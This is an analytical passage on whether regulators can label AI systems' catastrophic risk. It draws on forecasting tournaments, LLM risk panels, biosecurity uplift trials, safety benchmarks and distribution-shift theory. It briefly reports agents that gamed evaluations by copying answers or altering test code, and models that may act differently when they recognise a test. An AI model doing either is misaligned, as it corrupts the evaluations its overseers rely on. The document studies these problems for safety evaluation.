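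The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, which gives a regulator little reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's. More important for Cooke's method, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore have done little to settle the dispute.

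The comparison rests on only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, so it doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat a program that predicted no change. But for now, regulators have no track record they could use to decide whether to label a risk 3% or 0.38%.

Both groups predicted AI progress poorly. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

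| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts were less surprised by all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect the same general improvement in language models, so the evidence is closer to a single result that favours the experts by two or three to one. This evidence also concerns how fast AI improves, and a person can expect fast progress and still think catastrophe is unlikely. Forecasters don't underestimate all technology either, since both groups in the same tournament expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

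### Paying experts to predict each other

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, and with a suitable scoring formula, participants do best by reporting what they believe. This fails for catastrophes, even if the organisers are willing to wait to see what happens. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that experts have little interest in a prize they would collect after a global disaster. If the prize is only worth having when no disaster occurs, an expert who wants it does best by reporting a risk of zero.

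Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting each other's answers instead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the answers are in.

Rewarding forecasters for matching one another rests on the hope that the truth will be the easiest answer to agree on. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could each write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses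 the prize. But if everybody knows that Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie can match her only by working too, so 500 million becomes the only stable answer.

That argument assumes that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. It doesn't show that the answer is true. The more general model in the paper also assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average. If we drop that assumption, forecaster *i*'s information might be

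θ + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where θ is the true value, *b* is an error that everyone shares and *e*ᵢ is the forecaster's own error. In a large team, the individual errors nearly cancel, so the typical answer is θ + *b*. A forecaster who expects the other team to share the error maximises the prize by reporting θ + *b* as well. The distance between the two teams doesn't depend on *b*, so they could agree almost perfectly on a probability that is wrong by a factor of ten.

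Private information is another difficulty. In Lehmann's example, from a simpler game that pays people for matching labels, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most useful facts. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding one, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for an unpublished test that only one developer's staff have seen, and an estimate of a particular model's risk may depend on such a test. An employee who knew of an alarming result would earn more by leaving it out of their estimate, because the other forecasters wouldn't know about it.

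Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

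This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but weaker evidence that it produces accurate estimates when nobody knows the truth. The superforecasters on the reference panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, and Lehmann observes that participants may have believed such a panel would be more accurate than they were. Two panels estimating the risk from model M would be scored only against each other's estimates, not against real outcomes.

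In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations look sound in hindsight. Lehmann replies that the study only demonstrates the procedure, since nobody can observe the deaths that would have occurred under a different policy. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, he concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for practical use. In one experiment he describes, players of a related game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better than honest ones.

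Reciprocal scoring may still be a useful way to get careful estimates of what informed people think. A regulator that uses these estimates as labels should record them as a better-researched consensus.

### Why 241 language models agreed

Language models can supply probability estimates for very little money. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey, five times at each reasoning setting they offered, for a total of about $35. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

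Such close agreement among these models is less impressive than it would be among 241 independent experts. Like the models that rated incidents, they share much of their training text, which probably includes the survey and articles about it, and their developers use similar methods to train them to give acceptable answers. Experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of their explanations. Kauk considers the 10% unlikely to be an independent judgment and suggests that it reflects an average of what people have written.

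A standard formula shows how little such a panel may add. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* models reduces error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Adding another thousand models would hardly change it. The true correlation is unknown, because measuring it requires knowing the right answer. The narrow spread can't reveal it either, since a shared error leaves the spread as it was.

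Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help. Averages of five runs were quite consistent, with a reliability of 0.85 out of 1, but a model can consistently repeat a claim from a newspaper in its training data. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper ends of the models' ranges.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This result is harder to explain as simple repetition of training data. The more capable models may have better information about what AI can do. It is equally possible that their training data included more of what worried researchers have written, or that they learned it better. Kauk leaves the question open, and only tests on questions with known outcomes could show whether such a panel's estimates can be trusted at all.

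A classifier trained on these language models' answers would learn the models' average of opinions that people had written down. Because the answers vary less than the researchers' do, they would look like cleaner labels and the classifier would fit them better, but they contain less information about how uncertain people are.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Most training methods require one label per case, so the designers have to combine the experts' answers. Their method matters a great deal when the experts disagree. For the AI researchers, the label would be 5% using the median and 16.2% using the mean.

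In a hypothetical example, two panels of ten experts estimate the annual chance of a catastrophe. Everyone on the first panel says 10%, while five experts on the second say 0.1% and five say 20%. The mean is about 10% for both panels, although nobody on the second believes that figure. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds, which stops large probabilities from dominating small ones. It gives 10% for the first panel but 1.6% for the second.

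The mean is still the right number for some decisions. A regulator who trusts all ten experts equally, has to act now and wants to minimise the expected loss over the coming year should treat the two panels alike. The difference between the panels matters over longer periods. If the first panel is right, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 65%. In the second panel, half the experts' estimates imply a ten-year chance of about 1% and the other half's imply about 89%, for an average of 45%. This average is lower than 65% because a quiet first few years would be evidence for the optimists. A test that could show which half was right would also be very useful to the regulator, but a label of 10% doesn't show that the experts disagree.

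The MIT averages combine individual experts' uncertainty with disagreement between experts. An average of 20% for the top severity level could come from five experts who each gave it 20 of their 100 points, or from one who gave it all 100 and four who gave it none. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. The team has published its data, so anyone using the estimates can keep the individual answers instead of the averages.

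Keeping the answers from every Delphi round would also make sense, because the final round alone can't show why the estimates changed. If the estimates move closer together, the experts' written reasons may show whether they were persuaded by a good argument or followed the majority.

A single number loses little information when experts broadly agree, but the label should show when they don't. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses a panel made up mostly of language models to place political positions on a scale from −10 to +10. It treats a position as settled if the typical rater is within 1.5 points of the median, and reports a range if the typical distance is 3 points or more. A similar rule for small probabilities should compare ratios, because the difference between 0.1% and 1% can matter more than the difference between 20% and 21%.

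A classifier that outputs one number and minimises its squared error will learn the mean of the experts' answers, even if the training data includes each answer separately. To represent the experts' disagreement, it has to output a distribution, such as the share of experts who would put a model's risk below 1%, between 1% and 10%, or above 10%. The designers could measure how well the classifier predicts expert opinion by comparing those shares with the answers of experts left out of the training data.

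## Can dangerous-capability tests serve as labels?

Unlike an expert's estimate, which is an opinion, a dangerous-capability test records what an AI model did. A tester gives the model a task that would be useful in an attack, such as finding a flaw in a company's software or troubleshooting a virology experiment, and scores the result. Testers can repeat most of these tasks with every new model, so a regulator would have plenty of labels, and developers already use the scores to help assign risk tiers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. To use that result as a label for catastrophic risk, a regulator would have to know how success on such questions relates to the risk of an epidemic.

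### From a score to a catastrophe

At least five inferences separate a dangerous-capability test result from a label for catastrophic risk. One concerns uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases a person's success at a harmful task.

| Inference | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| From score to capability | The model passed by means that would also work outside the test, or failed because it lacked the skill |
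| From capability to uplift | A real user can get the help out of the model and could not have got it elsewhere |
| From uplift to an attempt | Somebody who wants to cause mass harm has access to the model and decides to try |
| From an attempt to success against defences | The attacker obtains the materials, avoids the police and makes no fatal mistake |
| From success to catastrophe | The weapon works at scale, and doctors and officials fail to contain the damage |

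The first assumption can fail because scores can be too high or too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which agents found the answers on blogs or altered the testing code so that it reported success. Other agents failed because they lacked a tool or because the scoring was faulty. In a test where agents handle airline customers' requests, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused leading agents' reliability to be underestimated by nearly 50%.

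Some historical data bear on the last two inferences. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of plots by terrorists and other non-state actors. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 214 ended in its use and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 ended in use and none caused 100 or more casualties. Some of the plotters may not have wanted mass casualties, and most had no language model to help them, so these proportions may not hold for AI-assisted attacks. But they show that the label "used a weapon" can apply to many more plots than the label "caused mass casualties".

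### Surrogate endpoints

When the outcome patients care about takes too long to observe, medical researchers often need a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for that outcome. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) gives the example of the CD4 count, the number of certain immune cells in the blood, which falls as an HIV infection progresses. Researchers can measure it long before they could count deaths.

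A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still mislead. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs to suppress those beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo. The irregular beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove it, and the drugs were dangerous themselves.

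In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out stricter criteria. As textbooks usually summarise them, the treatment *Z* must affect both the surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*, *S* must predict *T*, and *S* must capture the treatment's whole effect on *T*:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment she received must not help us predict whether she will die, and the heart drugs did not meet this condition.

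For an AI test, *S* is the score, *T* is a catastrophe and *Z* is any change to the model or its release. Moving a model from a guarded service to a public download page raises its risk but not its score. If the developer instead trains the model only to fail the test's 300 questions, the score drops, but an attacker who asks a different question gets as much help as before. Both changes violate Prentice's last condition. Without any catastrophes, nobody can check the other conditions that involve *T*.

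Later statisticians pooled many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this approach to tests of language-model products. A company that has updated its customer-service chatbot forty times could compare each change in test score with the change in complaints that followed. Developers can't make the same comparison for catastrophes because they have no outcome data to set against the test scores.

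Surrogates often prove unreliable even when outcome data exist. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs that won accelerated approval in the United States on surrogate evidence never reached full approval. It also warns that a good predictive model is not necessarily a good surrogate, and this applies directly to a classifier trained on test scores. Sample size is another problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many prompts a test needs before a clean result can support a claim of safety, and finds that existing public benchmarks are about a thousand times too small for rare harms.

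### The wet-lab trial of 2025

Researchers can test by experiment whether a model's capability translates into uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Language models were blocked for the other half.

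The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and this result is an example.

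However, the trial found signs of a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The language-model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling.

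So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a concern, such as a fivefold increase, and testing whether the data exclude it. On the main outcome, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a fivefold increase for these novices, models and tasks, which is more useful to know than that the difference was not significant.

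The models' mistakes and the participants' behavior help explain why o3's exam result did not carry over. In the cloning task, which involves assembling DNA, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. A novice would have had trouble noticing these mistakes, which an expert might have caught. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image to one.

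These figures may not hold for later models. A newer model that gets the DNA sequences right would remove an important obstacle for novices. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because users' skills and the tools built around models are also improving. The trial was in some ways easier than a real project, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks learning to use the models, so the trial may also have been harder in that respect.

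METR, which published a co-author's reflections on the trial, reports that four frontier models came out while it was running. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that such delays are also common in medical research, where the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

### Newer trials

Studies of similar models can produce very different labels. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the wet-lab trial with another 2026 study, in which novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity tasks at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A regulator looking for a single uplift figure for the models of mid-2025 could therefore choose 4.16 from the computer tasks, 1.42 from the pooled laboratory tasks or 0.79 from the core sequence.

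Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger study of planning, in which they asked 527 novices to plan a chemical, biological or radiological attack or the smuggling of nuclear material, with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. In a retest after Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer provided material uplift.

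The negative results for the other three domains are weaker evidence because Gupta and colleagues used a strict statistical correction for multiple comparisons, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks in safety research. Even the positive result rests on judgment, because nobody carried out the plans. Technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model's help an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while experts on terrorist operations gave them 19.6%.

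Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial from November in which novices wrote plans to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Beam gave less help according to the scoring rubric. The comparison is relevant to whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but a model could give no uplift over Kimi K3 and a lot over a search engine. The participants did no laboratory work, although Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

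Even a precise measure of uplift would leave the chance of an attempt, its success and its consequences to judgment. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the wet-lab trial. Before they saw the results, their median forecast was that 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. They also estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. In a follow-up survey, they considered imaginary repeats of the trial with newer models:

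| Success in the language-model group | Median chance of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in novices' success roughly doubled the estimated risk. The three points lie close to a straight line that would reach 0.2% if no novice succeeded, as if the respondents attributed two-thirds of the initial risk to other sources, such as laboratory accidents and trained biologists. That seems reasonable, but it is an opinion about the link between uplift and harm, which nobody has measured.

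### What safety benchmarks measure

Most tests never involve a human user. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing models. Of these, 81% cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) similarly finds, in 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, that high benchmark scores often did not lead to reliable benefits in use.

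A single benchmark score can also combine several properties. HarmBench measures how often models refuse harmful requests, and its items include 56 about chemical or biological harm and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. A model that refuses everything except the 56 chemical and biological requests would score 86%, the same as a model that refuses everything except 56 of the copyright requests, though few people would consider the two equally dangerous.

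In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain 81 models' results on HarmBench. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Their best statistical model with one tendency had an average prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench therefore lacks construct validity as a measure of one property, at least for these 81 models. Three related data sets were even less useful for comparing models, because almost every model passed almost every item.

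The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until a model is in use.

The evidence is weaker still for loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered that property's full scope and produced results that would apply outside the experiment. No study rated highly on the last criterion, external validity.

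Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. That phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, so a classifier's designers can't convert it into a probability. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. For situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge about itself, the rating could move from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly the reviewers scored the same studies. The systems studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect no responsible experiment could be realistic enough. For example, a researcher can't let a model try to spread across the real internet to find out whether it would succeed.

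### What a test can establish

Despite these problems, a single genuine success proves that a capability exists. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network and its logs show no shortcut, evaluators can conclude without a base rate that it has this capability.

Failure can be informative too, if the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. This is called elicitation, and it may include removing refusals, supplying tools, allowing plenty of computing time and trying many prompts. Suppose the testers start with a 30% belief that a model has a capability, and their methods would reveal it 90% of the time if it were there. After a failed test, the probability is

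(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If elicitation is weak and would reveal the capability only 40% of the time, the same failure leaves the probability at about 20%. The testers don't know the true detection rate, and in the airline test a standard procedure badly underestimated a model. But if a route to catastrophe requires a capability that the model really lacks, the model can't contribute by that route, regardless of what attackers want or how weak the defences are.

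METR notes that companies used to cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks to help rule out risks, but models now outperform experts on most of those benchmarks. A high score can't rule out the danger, and the wet-lab trial shows that it doesn't establish that a model provides much uplift either.

A test can honestly supply a label such as this:

> On 4 March 2027, model M completed 14 of 20 tasks with its filters off, using the listed tools and computing budget. Its logs showed no shortcuts.

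An uplift trial can supply a label that gives the ratio between the success rates of people who used an AI model and people who used an alternative. The label can also include the ratio's uncertainty and describe the participants, the models and the alternative. It does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

A classifier could still learn to predict such labels, and researchers could check its predictions by running the tests. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Too few trials exist to fit such a formula for laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of uplift. Three took place in a laboratory, and two of those had ten participants or fewer. With three results and five benchmarks, infinitely many formulas would fit the data perfectly. Running a trial every six months, as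 METR proposes, would take ten years to produce twenty more.

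## Would a score learned from past systems hold for future ones?

Most of the models in twenty more laboratory trials would be years out of date by the time the trials finished. Other labels also go out of date, though more slowly. A classifier learns from existing systems, but a regulator mostly wants scores for systems that are about to appear. Whether the scores hold for the new systems depends on how those systems, and the world around them, differ from the old.

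### Three kinds of distribution shift

Covariate shift means that the features take new values while their relation to harm stays the same. A classifier trained on AI agents that can handle five-hour tasks may have to score one that can handle twelve-hour tasks. The rule it learned may also work for the new agent, but the training data contain no similar agent to check it against.

Label shift is a change in the base rate. Suppose that 1% of AI systems contribute to a serious break-in each year, and that a classifier correctly gives one system a 10% chance. A criminal group then starts selling attack software that works with any model, and the overall rate rises to 5%. If dangerous and harmless systems otherwise look as they did before, Bayes' rule multiplies every system's odds by

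(0.05/0.95) / (0.01/0.99) ≈ 5.2

Odds of 1 to 9 become 5.2 to 9, so the correct score is now 37%. The classifier still separates higher-risk from lower-risk cases as well as before, but its probabilities are much too low until someone rescales them to the new base rate. That is feasible for break-ins but not for catastrophes.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and harm, which can happen when a model's surroundings change. For example, if DNA synthesis companies start screening every order, a model with the same virology score becomes less dangerous.

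### How fast the systems are changing

The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Humans can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's launch paper as revised in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra.

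Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can carry over from one move to the next. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a training set mixed scores from different harnesses, a change in settings would look like a leap in capability.

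METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have put its horizon at about six and a half hours.

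However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both figures. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a human eight hours or more. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on those 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A classifier that treats every doubling as an equal step would be inaccurate over part of the scale.

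METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

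The earlier plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. The pace may also be rising. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure.

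Results on real work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that benchmark-based horizons greatly exceed what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a horizon of a given length indicates less practical ability than it used to, which would be concept shift in one of the most obvious features for a risk classifier.

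### A benchmark that no longer separates systems

A benchmark is saturated when the systems under test score so close to the maximum that it can hardly tell them apart. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much computation the model spends on each answer. A classifier would treat two of them as two systems:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score with the reasoning-preserving harness | Score with the Standard harness |
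|---|---|---|
| Medium | 98.4% | 38.6% |
| Maximum | 98.6% | 62.7% |

Suppose the classifier adds one point of risk for every ten percentage points on ARC-AGI-3. From the first column of scores it would add 9.84 and 9.86 points, so the two systems look the same. From the second it would add 3.86 and 6.27. Both systems can solve almost all the games with the better harness, but scores near 100% can't show how they would differ on something harder.

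This has already happened with a test closer to catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so later models can at best equal it. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI restricts it to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

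Replacing a saturated test with a harder one leaves older systems without scores unless somebody tests them again. Combining many tests into an index extends the scale but can hide differences between skills. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra leads because of mathematics, where it scores 170. On software, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167, and software skill probably matters more for cyberattacks than mathematical skill does.

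### What theory can guarantee

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers trained on one population and used on another. Its standard result, from the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, sets a ceiling on the error. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) states it as a sum of three terms:

error on new systems ≤ error on old systems + *d* + λ

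Error here means the share of systems for which a rule gives the wrong yes-or-no answer. The designers can measure it on past systems with a held-out test, but for catastrophic risk they would have only proxy labels to test against.

The distance *d* measures how different the two sets of inputs are. Any two rules that the classifier could have learned will disagree on some share of the old systems and some share of the new ones. The largest difference between those two shares, across all pairs of rules, is *d*. For example, one rule might classify every system as safe, while another classifies a system as dangerous if it scores above 10% on ARC-AGI-3. The rules agree on every model tested in March and disagree on both Claude Opus 5 and Astra. If those two models are the new population, *d* is 1 and the ceiling on the error is 100% or more, so it guarantees nothing.

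Finally, λ is the lowest total any single rule can achieve when its error on the old systems is added to its error on the new ones.

The proof compares the learned rule, *h*, with the best single rule, *h*\*. Whenever *h* is wrong about a new system, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. So *h*'s error on new systems is at most *h*\*'s error there plus the share of new systems on which the rules disagree. That share can exceed the share of old systems on which they disagree by no more than *d*. On old systems, the rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

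The distance requires no labels, and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers can calculate it from data. The same paper warns against ignoring λ, which researchers usually assume is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ "nonestimable", and a small example shows why.

Suppose a classifier sees one feature, whether a system can write working attack code, and that half of the old systems and half of the new ones can. Every old system with this skill contributed to a break-in and no other system did. The classifier learns to call the code-writing systems dangerous. It makes no errors on old systems, and *d* is zero. Now consider two possible futures:

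- The pattern continues. The same rule is right about every new system, so λ is 0.
- Criminals connect the other systems to a free program that writes the attack code for them, and every new system contributes to a break-in. The learned rule is wrong about half of the new systems. A rule that calls everything dangerous is right about all of them but wrong about half of the old ones, so λ is 0.5.

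The features are identical in both futures, so only the outcomes of the new systems can show which future has occurred. By the time a regulator has those outcomes, it no longer needs to predict them.

A large λ removes the guarantee and also means that no rule can do well on both old and new systems. Any rule's error rates on the two add up to at least λ, so a rule that is perfect on old systems must be wrong about at least that share of new ones. According to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), if λ is too large, a classifier trained on the old population can never be approximately correct on the new one.

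*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ in the bound with the distance between the old and new relations of features to labels, but measuring that distance also requires labels from the new systems. Another approach is to reduce *d* by choosing features on which the two populations look alike, but this can raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning* reports a case in which such features had a much higher λ than those of an ordinary image-recognition network. In our example, designers could make a 2026 model look just like a 2023 one by dropping benchmark scores and training compute from the features, but they would lose the information about what it can do.

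### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. Suppose a classifier predicts results on an uplift test, and its designers hold back 99 systems whose results they know. They list the 99 prediction errors from smallest to largest and find that the 90th is 12 points. They then add "plus or minus 12 points" to every new prediction. If the next system is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, and so of being no larger than 12 points. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but its ranges will be wider.

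"Like the others" here means that the 100 systems must be exchangeable, so that every order of them is equally probable. A system built after the other 99, with methods that their developers didn't have, breaks this condition. If the classifier underestimates every newer system by 20 points, the range will miss every time, even though its stated coverage is still 90%.

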